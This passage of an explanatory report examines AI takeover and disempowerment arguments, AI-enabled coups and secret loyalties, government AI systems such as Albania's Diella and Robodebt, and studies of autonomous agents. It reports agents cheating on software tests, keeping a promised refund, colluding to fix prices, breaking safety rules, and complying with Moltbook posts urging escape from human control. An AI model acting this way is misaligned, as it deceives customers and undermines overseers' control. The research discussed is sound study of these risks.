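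The study supports only part of the case for gradual disempowerment. It found that people sometimes let a chatbot replace their own judgement and often like the result, but it didn't measure whether institutions still need people. Its definition of disempowerment also excludes the loss of a skill that doesn't affect someone's judgement or values, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars once GPS exists. A tax office whose staff had forgotten how to calculate a tax bill might therefore not count as disempowered.

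Sharma and colleagues suggest that before people compete against AI agents, they will probably compete against teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams win because they are more efficient, but their work doesn't reflect what their human members value, important decisions could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

### Would people let it happen?

Voters could intervene long before they lost control. Arbel and colleagues point out that people will still elect representatives and regulate AI. Voters could ban AI from critical sectors, or let AI-run companies grow only after they had proved trustworthy. They could also tax those companies and give the money to people who lost their jobs.

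*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the vote is enough. Institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will bypass it, which gives people less practice at using it. Eventually citizens may keep their formal authority but lack the expertise to challenge a decision. If a benefits office had relied on software for twenty years, a minister could order the staff to switch it off, but claimants would go unpaid if nobody remembered how to process a claim.

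A government can guard against this by paying officials to keep their skills, much as airlines have pilots practise flying by hand. But Kulveit and colleagues expect that the more a safeguard costs, the harder firms will try to get around it, and that countries which limit AI may fall behind those that don't. They regard such limits as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Their pessimism is most convincing where AI is far better than people, because human checks cost the most there. A democracy can probably afford a check that costs 2 per cent of output, but probably not one that costs half.

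Owners of capital could lose power as well as workers, even though they would profit from automation. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who compares today's owners to the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison supports relative disempowerment better than absolute disempowerment, because many aristocratic families lost influence but stayed rich.

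Competition might also protect people, since a firm that ignores its customers loses them. This works only for people with money to spend, so the protection would weaken as wages fell. Customers must also be able to tell what is good for them. Users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave high ratings to conversations that risked distorting their judgement, so a company that competed for approval might make the problem worse. But people notice some harms, and a company whose chatbot kept ruining its customers' relationships would presumably lose business.

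In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks Kulveit and colleagues' theory leaves out politics, because it describes only feedback that makes matters worse and treats the public as onlookers. People would probably fight back, as they have before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise. He also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different institutions. One country could slide towards machine rule while another avoided it.

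He is right that the theory says too little about resistance, but his examples partly support it. The machine-breakers didn't stop the machines. The writers won limits on how studios use AI, and they had leverage because the studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that leverage to disappear, so resistance would probably work best while employers and governments still rely on people. Jedlička also expects workers and firms that depend on AI to defend it, so the public might be divided.

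### If AI systems seized control

A burglar doesn't need to own a house to occupy it, and an AI system strong enough to take control wouldn't need a right to govern. The philosopher Leonard Dung sets out the case for expecting this. Dung (2024), in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, relies on four premises:

1. By 2100, people will be able to build AI that is capable of permanently disempowering humanity.
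2. If people can build such AI, someone will, because the incentives are strong and coordination is difficult.
3. Some powerful AI will be misaligned, because alignment is a hard technical problem and many groups may build powerful systems.
4. Misaligned AI of this kind will try to disempower humanity, because doing so is useful for a wide range of goals.

Dung concludes that if an AI system is capable of disempowering humanity by 2100 and tries to, it will succeed. Whether this follows depends on what "capable" means. If it means only that an AI could succeed in favourable conditions, the conclusion doesn't follow, because people or other AI systems might stop it, just as a football team capable of beating the champions may still lose to them. If it means that the AI would succeed whenever it tried, the conclusion follows, but the first premise becomes much harder to establish.

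The last premise rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals often call for the same means. In a well-known thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system aims only to make paperclips. Even without malice, it might eliminate people because they could switch it off and because their bodies contain material for more paperclips. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which restates the argument in similar steps, notes that critics can resist it in many ways.

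Seizing power could be useful to an AI system without being worth doing. Almost everyone could use more money, but few people rob banks, because they might get caught and they have other ways to earn it. An AI system with a modest goal might likewise do better by asking its operator for what it needs. People who expect AI systems to seek power can reply that it takes only one system for which seizing power looks worthwhile. But that system would also have to be stronger than everyone who opposed it, including people with AI systems of their own.

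Dung's argument doesn't settle whether disempowerment would be quick. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is an abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken society over many years until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

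Her scenario is set in 2040. Fake material has polluted public debate, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Mass surveillance has eroded trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem might be manageable alone, but together they leave society so fragile that a modest shock could bring it down. Jedlička's complaint about missing resistance applies here too.

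Kasirzadeh's scenario and gradual disempowerment both unfold slowly, but they end differently. Kulveit and colleagues mostly describe institutions that keep running, perhaps efficiently, without serving people. In Kasirzadeh's scenario the institutions fail, and the collapsed society may have no ruler at all, human or machine. Her scenario is relevant to machine rule mainly because weakened institutions would be easier to seize, and frightened people might be more willing to hand them over.

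### People who rule through obedient machines

AI could also concentrate power if it did exactly what its owners wanted. In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) consider how a small group, or even one person, might use advanced AI to take over a country. They think that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects, and that established democracies would be at risk too.

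The danger has the same source as gradual disempowerment. As *AI-enabled coups* points out, even dictators today rely on other people to stay in power. In August 1991 a coup in Moscow collapsed after elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI systems that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this check.

Forethought, the research organisation that published the work, lists three risk factors. Institutions might build an AI workforce that is loyal only to the person in charge. Someone might give AI systems secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that systems that appeared to serve the public would later help a plotter. A few people might have sole access to the most powerful systems and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers.

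*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three forms such a coup could take. Plotters could subvert an existing army, or a private group could build its own AI-controlled force. Without military force, an elected leader could also use AI to dismantle the courts and other checks on his power while staying in office.

Whether this would be machine rule depends on how much the rulers still decided. They might choose only the broad aims and leave AI systems to decide who got a permit and whom the police arrested. If the rulers could still change those decisions, this would be the danger Wiener thought was nearer, though everyone else might find the arrangement just as hard to reverse as machine rule.

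Better alignment wouldn't remove this danger and could increase it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes a dilemma in which a misaligned system powerful enough to dominate humanity might take control for itself, while an aligned one would give whoever commanded it more power than anyone can plausibly be trusted with. Alignment therefore also requires deciding whose instructions the system follows.

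Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers set rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and share their most capable systems with several parties. They also recommend that governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier, so that a single hidden loyalty couldn't compromise all of it. Sharing the most capable systems adds risk, because each additional party might misuse them or lose control of them.

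People who used AI to seize power might not keep it. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that they would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take that power for themselves, because the plotters would have to trust the systems to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to control them.

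## How much governing do AI systems do today?

Governments already use AI systems for public work, though for much smaller jobs than a coup. How much power a system has depends on how much of each decision people leave to it. Suppose a town council uses software to handle requests for parking permits. It could do so at any of four levels:

1. Advising: the software tells a clerk which rules apply, and she decides.
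2. Drafting: it writes the decision letter, which has no effect until she signs it.
3. Deciding subject to review: it grants or refuses the permit, and a person can change the result.
4. Deciding alone: it grants or refuses the permit, and nobody is in a position to change the result.

The levels describe what happens in practice, which may differ from the official rules. If a clerk signs 400 letters a day without reading them, the software is making the decisions, even if its official role is only to draft. An appeal that takes two years is little use to a driver who needs to park within days. Asking who could overrule a system, and whether they ever do, therefore helps to place it on the scale.

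### Albania's "AI minister"

The Albanian government's website lists an AI system called Diella as "Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence". The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), which runs the state's computer systems, launched Diella in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the online portal for public services. It answered questions and helped people obtain documents. By September, according to the government, it had handled 972,000 interactions, and 36,000 documents carried its digital seal.

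Prime Minister Edi Rama announced the promotion on 11 September 2025. Diella would oversee public procurement, the state's buying from private firms. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025) describes the job as assessing every bid independently and objectively, so that tenders would be "100% free of corruption". Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that several former ministers were in prison or on trial, which gave the promise obvious appeal. Rama later told the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, accepts no coffees and fears no reprisals, according to Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026). His proposal was a small version of the governing machine Dubarle had imagined, which would make up for the failings of politicians.

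A system that chose the winners of state contracts would be at least at the third level, but the president's decrees did not give Diella that power. Diella was not on the list of ministers (DW, *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister*, 2025). The decree of 12 September that appointed Rama also made him responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", and a second decree, on the cabinet, repeated this three days later. Rama therefore had authority over a system that was supposed to prevent corruption in his own government's contracts.

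On 18 September Rama had Diella address parliament. It appeared on the screens as a figure in traditional dress and asked members to judge it by its function, not its origin. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. The government's programme still passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, according to Fortune (2025). Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that Rama had created a distraction, because the opposition ended up debating an avatar instead of the programme. In late October Rama announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 children, meaning an AI assistant for each Socialist member of parliament, as McCarthy Tétrault (2025) explains.

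Diella showed little sign of governing anything. Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called it "just a chatbot" in October 2025, and by then the government had published nothing about its training data, code or who supervised it. A year after the announcement, Diella had no ministry, staff or budget, according to Pérez (2026) in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. Journalists at the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network could not establish what part it played in tenders, and the head of the procurement agency said the system was still in development. Apart from issuing certificates, which usually leaves little to decide, its known work was at the first level.

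### The case against Diella's appointment

Albania's constitution requires ministers to be adult citizens of sound mind, and lawyers pointed out that a program meets none of these requirements. Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to annul the parts of the decrees that mentioned Diella. They argued that the president had invented a ministerial structure and given Rama responsibilities that no law provided for.

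The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. Its grounds were largely procedural. It held that it could not review the disputed provisions in the abstract, because they concerned one named office-holder and set no general rule. It also held that these members had no standing to bring a dispute about the division of powers, because they had not identified any power of their own that the decrees infringed.

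Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) reports that the court found Diella to be an AI platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, used as a tool for processing procurement data. The rules on who may become a minister did not apply, because nobody had appointed Diella as one. The government kept its decrees only because the judges gave Diella's title less weight than the opposition had.

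The judges also set out limits on any public use of AI. Software cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a power that the law gives to an official, and the official stays responsible for what the software does. Institutions must supervise such systems and be able to suspend them if someone might have tampered with the data. The conditions are sensible, but the court attached them to a case it had declined to review, and one judge who agreed with the result complained that the majority had gone beyond what the petitioners asked. Two others, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the provisions, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

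### The face, the agency and the new model

Diella's face and voice belong to the actor Anila Bisha. She says she signed a contract in December 2024 allowing the state to use them for the e-Albania assistant for one year. She learned that Diella had become a minister while watching the cabinet presentation, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026). Bisha sued Rama, the Council of Ministers, AKSHI and the company that helped make the avatar, and asked for €1 million. The government says the claim has no basis. By March 2026 a court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but had let the main case go ahead, Ta Nea reports. If Bisha wins, the government may have to replace Diella's face, but the case doesn't affect what the software may do in procurement.

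The corruption investigation damages Rama's original argument more. In December 2025 a special court put senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Prosecutors accuse them of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which relays reporting by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds that the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. The agency's director and deputy director face charges, but as of August the investigation was still open and nobody had been indicted. Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

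Even if a court clears everyone, the case shows a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible minister. Bribes may not work on a program, but somebody writes its scoring rules and decides which documents it sees. An official who wanted a cousin's firm to win could make "ten years of experience in the district" worth 30 points, and the program would apply the rule as written. Automation would reduce corruption only if outsiders could inspect the rules more easily than they can inspect an official's motives.

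Most recently, on 17 November 2026, Diella presented a new model of centralised procurement in a video message. The assistant is now in version 4.0 and has handled more than three million interactions and 160,000 documents, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026). In the new model, AI will analyse risks and prepare paperwork. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that Diella will keep a virtual file on each business, so firms will no longer have to collect documents for every bid. Rama also announced a second assistant, "Gjoni", to work alongside Diella, according to 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026).

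These are advising and drafting jobs, useful if the software works. A risk score could still become more than advice if officials came to reject every bidder it flagged. Rama now describes the project modestly. Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he said at the United Nations in September that no machine has democratic legitimacy, and that every public decision must have a human institution and a named, accountable person behind it.

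### Laws that AI systems draft

An AI system has already written a law. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in southern Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that stops the city from charging residents for a new water meter when thieves steal the old one. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked ChatGPT for the text and submitted it unchanged. He told his colleagues only after it had become law, and said they would never have put it to a vote if they had known.

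The program only drafted the law, since 36 councillors had to approve the text and any of them could have proposed changes. They didn't know a program had written it, but that matters less than it first seems, because legislators often vote on bills that staff or lobbyists wrote, and the quality of a clause doesn't depend on who wrote it. Still, they might have read the text differently had they known, because a person who drafts a bill can usually explain why a clause is there. Rosário could explain why he wanted a law about meters, but not why the program had chosen particular words.

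The ordinance took effect that November, and larger governments have since announced similar plans. Kolt treats these as early signs of AI's growing role in producing law. In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office and said AI would help write new laws and review existing ones. Officials expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. The system is meant to track how laws affect the population and the economy and to suggest amendments, which would give it some influence over which laws the government reconsiders as well as how they are worded.

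In June 2025 the UAE's government said that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. The system would have a seat but no vote, so it would still be at the first level. The cabinet and the country's rulers can reject anything it proposes, but few others can, because the Federal National Council has only an advisory role in legislation. A country without a parliament that can vote down bad drafts depends more heavily on its ministers to read them carefully.

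The news organisation ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini. Officials hoped that Gemini could produce a draft in under half an hour, and staff had already used it on an aviation rule that was not yet public. The department's general counsel told colleagues that a rule only needed to be "good enough", not perfect or even very good. Transport rules cover matters such as aircraft maintenance and gas pipelines, where a badly worded requirement could kill people.

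On paper, several groups could still change or block a rule that Gemini drafts. The department's lawyers can rewrite the draft, and the White House reviews important rules. Agencies must normally publish a proposal and consider public comments before finalizing it, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency can't justify.

The supervision could weaken, though, because faster drafting doesn't make anyone read faster. Suppose an agency lawyer spends 20 working days writing a rule and five days checking it. In a year of 250 working days, she completes ten rules. If software writes the drafts instantly, she can check 50. If her superiors want 100, she has to check each one in half the time. The software's first draft is then more likely to become law, so she has less control over the rules even though her authority is the same.

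Kolt also warns that an AI agent that drafts a statute and another that helps decide a case under it might run on the same model, since only a few companies make the leading ones. A bias in that model could then enter the law at both stages. Courts normally correct some of the legislature's mistakes because judges bring different assumptions to the text, but they would correct fewer if they relied on the same model as the legislature.

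### Could an AI system be a judge?

Some American federal judges use AI for research and drafting. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, an appeals judge, described asking chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping", a question that had come up in an insurance case. He thought the answers might help establish the word's ordinary meaning. In October 2025 two district judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help prepare orders that contained serious errors. Both judges had already withdrawn the orders. The judges still held the power to decide, but they had issued the orders without anyone properly checking the drafts.

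Experiments have tested what would happen if a model made the decision itself. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had previously given to 31 federal judges. The four versions of the case varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision. Legally, only precedent should matter. Sympathy swayed the human judges, but precedent had no noticeable effect on them, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Posner and Saran could not get the model to decide more like the judges by changing its instructions.

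Their *Silicon Formalism* (2026) repeated the exercise with a newer model, GPT-5, using a dispute over which state's law applied to a car accident. The model reached the legally correct result every time, while the 61 federal judges who had taken the original test did so about half the time.

The model may be the better judge of a dispute about a clear rule. But sympathy sometimes alerts a judge to a consequence that the rule's drafters never considered, and a legal system that removed sympathy would lose that warning. Both experiments also used tidy, invented files and didn't test the ability to decide which witness to believe, which is much of the work in a real trial.

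Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025) tested language models on questions of legal interpretation, repeatedly rephrasing the questions without changing their meaning and comparing the models' answers with a survey of ordinary people. The models' judgements varied a great deal with the phrasing, the choice of model, and the method used to turn a model's output into a verdict. Choi also found that the extra training that makes a raw model into a helpful chatbot can move its answers away from how people use words.

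These findings are compatible, because a model can apply a rule consistently when given the same file yet change its answer when the dispute is worded differently. In a lawsuit the lawyers choose the words, and they would soon learn which phrasing wins. An AI judge might ignore sympathy for a defendant but still favor whoever could afford to test ten thousand versions of a brief beforehand. For now, that is a reason to keep such systems at the first two levels, where a human judge can ask the question again in her own words.

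### Robodebt and the Dutch benefits scandal

The systems that have done the most harm in government were much simpler. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia ran a scheme that became known as Robodebt to find people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It compared the income they had reported to the benefits agency with their yearly income in tax records. Because benefits depended on income in each fortnight, the scheme divided the yearly figure evenly across the fortnights.

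Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and honestly claimed benefits for the other half. She earned $26,000 that year, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. The calculation applied that average to the fortnights when she was out of work, so she appeared to have been overpaid. She then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from an employer that no longer existed.

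Officials checked such mismatches by hand until 2016, when the government automated the process and could send far more notices with far less checking. It used income averaging to claim more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people. In 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging alone was invalid, and it later repaid the money. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "neither fair nor legal".

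Formally, Robodebt was at the third level, because people could ask for a review or appeal to a tribunal. Some did, and as early as 2017 a tribunal member found that averaging could not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal those decisions, but it kept using the method on everyone else. The system in effect decided alone for people who didn't know how to appeal or who paid out of fear.

Officials were more involved in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, but that didn't prevent the harm. The tax authority wrongly treated more than 25,000 parents as fraudsters and often demanded back all the money they had received, sometimes over a missing signature. From 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications to examine, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. An official then reviewed each high-risk application, but the model gave no reason for the score.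 Strict laws and officials' own suspicions caused much of the harm, and the model helped determine who suffered it. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### Title and power

These two programs affected far more people's lives than Albania's virtual minister has so far, even though neither had a title, a face or any legal rights, and averaging a year's income takes only simple arithmetic.

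| System | Official position | What it did, or is meant to do | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diella | "Virtual minister" | Advises; some drafting planned | The prime minister and procurement officials |
| UAE's National AI System | Advisory member of the cabinet | Advises | The cabinet and the rulers |
| ChatGPT in Porto Alegre | None | Drafted an ordinance | The city council |
| Gemini at the Department of Transportation | None | Drafts rules | Agency lawyers, the White House and the courts |
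| Chatbots in American courts | None | Advise and draft | The judge, then an appeal court |
| Dutch risk model | None | Chose whom to investigate | Officials who couldn't see its reasons |
| Robodebt | None | Decided, subject to review | Officials, tribunals and ministers, who were slow to act |

Ministers chose Robodebt and were able to end it, so it was not machine rule. But ending it took years, even though the mistake was simple enough to explain with one woman's payslips. An error inside a system that nobody fully understands could take longer to find. A law against AI ministers would not have cancelled any of the false debts in Australia, though it would have spared Albania a court case.

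## What happens when AI agents work together or run a business with little supervision?

Robodebt could do its damage with simple arithmetic because officials had built the rest of the scheme around the calculation. An AI system that directed a society would have to do far more by itself, including working for long periods without help, managing money and suppliers, and coordinating with other systems. People would also want to know whether it kept to the limits they gave it. Researchers have tested AI agents on each of these, with very uneven results.

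### How long a task can an agent finish alone?

The best-known measure of independent work by AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR records how long skilled people take on a large set of tasks, mostly in software. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that predicts each agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. An agent's "50 per cent time horizon" is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50 per cent. The horizon measures how hard a task the agent can manage, based on the time a person would need, and the agent usually works several times faster.

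How quickly success falls as tasks get longer matters as much as the 50 per cent horizon. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in early 2026, that horizon was at least 16 hours. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80 per cent horizon as about four hours. If the 50 per cent horizon were exactly 16 hours, a curve of METR's type through both points would give a 16 ÷ (16 + *t*) chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours.

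| Time a person needs | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 94% |
| 4 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 29% |

Much government work consists of huge numbers of short tasks. An agent on this curve that handled a million ten-minute benefit claims a year would get about 10,000 wrong. The 99 per cent row is the least certain, because METR would need many more short tasks to measure such high reliability accurately.

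But failures are less random than they appear from the curve. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could learn which jobs not to give such an agent, at least while the work stayed the same.

For most of 2026, METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270, depending on how METR counted the tasks on which the model had cheated. METR's estimates could be very uncertain even without cheating. Its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

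Equal multiples of task length don't represent equal progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November 2026, includes much longer tasks in its set. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

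### Work without an answer key

A computer could check the results of METR's original tasks. The November update added tasks that require judgement, and the models did much worse on them. When the models were asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

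A likely reason is the way developers train them. A program either passes its tests or fails them, so a model can learn from millions of attempts. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that long-range planning offers no such check, and that early mistakes compound with every later step. Governing is mostly work of this kind. Ten years after a government decides to close a hospital, people may still disagree about whether the decision was right.

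Agents also do worse in real workplaces than on METR's tasks. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents completed 46 per cent of two- to four-hour research jobs without human help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For jobs of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents did well at monitoring the training of new models (79 per cent) and badly at writing the software that serves models to users (25 per cent). Naam calculates that agents reach 80 per cent success only on jobs of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

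Part of the gap comes from how METR counts time. Its testers start out knowing nothing about the project, as a new employee would. An expert who already knows the project might need a tenth as long, so what METR counts as a week's work could take them half a day. Real jobs also have vague instructions and depend on other people. On the other hand, researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Epoch AI, a research institute, tried six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capabilities, on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the institute's standard for an employee.

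In a report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before late 2025, and that AI accounted for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Both estimates are very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers said they used the models mainly as assistants. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents at OpenAI also rarely did high-level planning. If METR's estimates are roughly right, AI systems can greatly speed up an institution's work while people still choose its direction.

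### Agents that run shops

An agent running a business faces problems that a self-contained task doesn't have, such as customers who lie and mistakes that cost money weeks later. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, put a version of Claude, which they called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its instructions described it as the owner of a vending machine who had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero, according to Willison, in *Project Vend*. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

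Claudius lost money. It was good at finding suppliers, including two for Dutch specialities a customer wanted, but employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes for far less than they cost. At one point it became confused about whether it was a person. Anthropic concluded that it "would not hire" Claudius to run an office vending business.

A second phase used newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, and added machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks were "largely eliminated". The Decoder notes that Claudius could still be manipulated and still tended to make legal mistakes. It was once ready to lock in a price for a large purchase of onions in January, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 law bans trading in onion futures.

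The improvement shows that an agent can run a simple business at a profit if people design the procedures and do the physical work. It is weak evidence about how an agent would run a larger firm, because all the customers worked for the company that owned the shop. They may also have been harder to deal with than ordinary shoppers, since many enjoyed trying to trick the agent.

Simulations allow longer and more repeatable trials. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, had models run a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one human who tried. But its results varied widely, and every model had runs that failed. In one, the model acted as if it had closed the business, treated the continuing daily fee as theft and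 tried to report it to the FBI.

Later models rarely collapse like this, and their failures look more like a ruthless manager's. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year, a record at the time. It had also promised a customer a refund and then kept the money, and in a version with competitors it had persuaded rival agents to fix prices. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, which partly explains this behaviour. But we would still expect a human manager with those instructions to know that price-fixing is illegal. An AIC under Delaware's draft would need an agent that knew this too, and higher profits are not evidence that it does.

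Agents also overlook limits when they have no incentive to. ShellBench, a 2026 test based on more than 10 million real interactions, gives agents personal chores involving emails, calendars and bills. The leading models failed more than a third of their attempts and broke at least one safety requirement in 15.7 per cent, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. In one task, 79.5 per cent of attempts failed to allow for collecting a child from school. About a tenth of the attempts that produced the right result still broke a safety rule, and an employer who checked only results would have missed these violations.

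### Did the agents on Moltbook form a society?

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. People could read it but post only through an agent. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examines nine days of activity, in which 27,269 agents wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments.

In less than a week, the agents produced many of the outward signs of a society. They discussed government and trade, offered one another support and founded a religion called Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a lobster god. Some manifestos against humanity were popular, but posts friendly to humans outnumbered hostile ones by 21 to 1. Zhang and colleagues identified these topics by searching for keywords. They found nearly 100,000 mentions of governance, which shows that agents wrote about governing but not that any agent obeyed a rule. Language models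 can write about governing because people have written so much about it.

The pattern of replies was much less like a society, and Zhang and colleagues call the result an "illusion of sociality". Of the pairs of agents in contact, only 4.1 per cent replied to each other. Almost nine in ten comments answered the original post rather than another comment, and no exchange went more than four replies deep, whereas threads on Reddit often pass ten. Nearly half of the site's communities went inactive within an hour of being created. The agents that wrote most about consciousness and autonomy interacted with 38 per cent fewer partners than the group that wrote next most about them.

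After only nine days, a new forum for people might also look thin beside Reddit. Other researchers did find similarities to human communities, such as a few posts getting most of the attention, but the inequality was extreme. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) summarises one study in which the top tenth of posts received 96.64 per cent of all upvotes.

It is also unclear how much the agents did on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents and describes the site as having no human users in the loop. But Zhang and colleagues found that posting rose and fell with the working day in North America and Europe, which suggests that people were prompting many of the agents. About one agent in seven showed signs of sharing an owner with others. One operation posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times under 136 names.

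The agents were also poor at protecting themselves from bad influence. The four most popular posts on the site were attempts at manipulation, and several urged agents to free themselves from human control. Agents treated hostile posts as interesting philosophy in 17 per cent of responses, warned against or reported them in 7.5 per cent, and complied in 4.9 per cent. If agents like these held public power, someone might be able to redirect some of them with a stirring post.

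### Conventions that nobody chose

Agents on Moltbook had little to gain from answering one another. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli tested what happens when agents are rewarded for agreeing. They put copies of a language model into groups of 24 to 200. In each round, two random members picked a name from a list without consulting each other. Both gained points if the names matched and lost points if they didn't. Each copy had a record of only its own last few rounds and no information about the wider group.

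Whole groups nevertheless settled on a single name. When two copies happened to choose the same name, they tended to reuse it with new partners, who then picked it up. Some names won more often than chance would predict, even when individual copies had shown no preference between them. A small minority that always used a different name could switch the whole group to that name, although the size of the minority needed varied greatly between models.

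The choice of a name is trivial, and the experimenters supplied the reward, so the experiment involved coordination but no politics. But if many AI agents shared public work, testing each agent alone could miss a bias that appears only when they interact. If several agents handled planning applications and learned from one another's decisions, they might settle on a rule that no official had approved.

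### The Hugging Face incident

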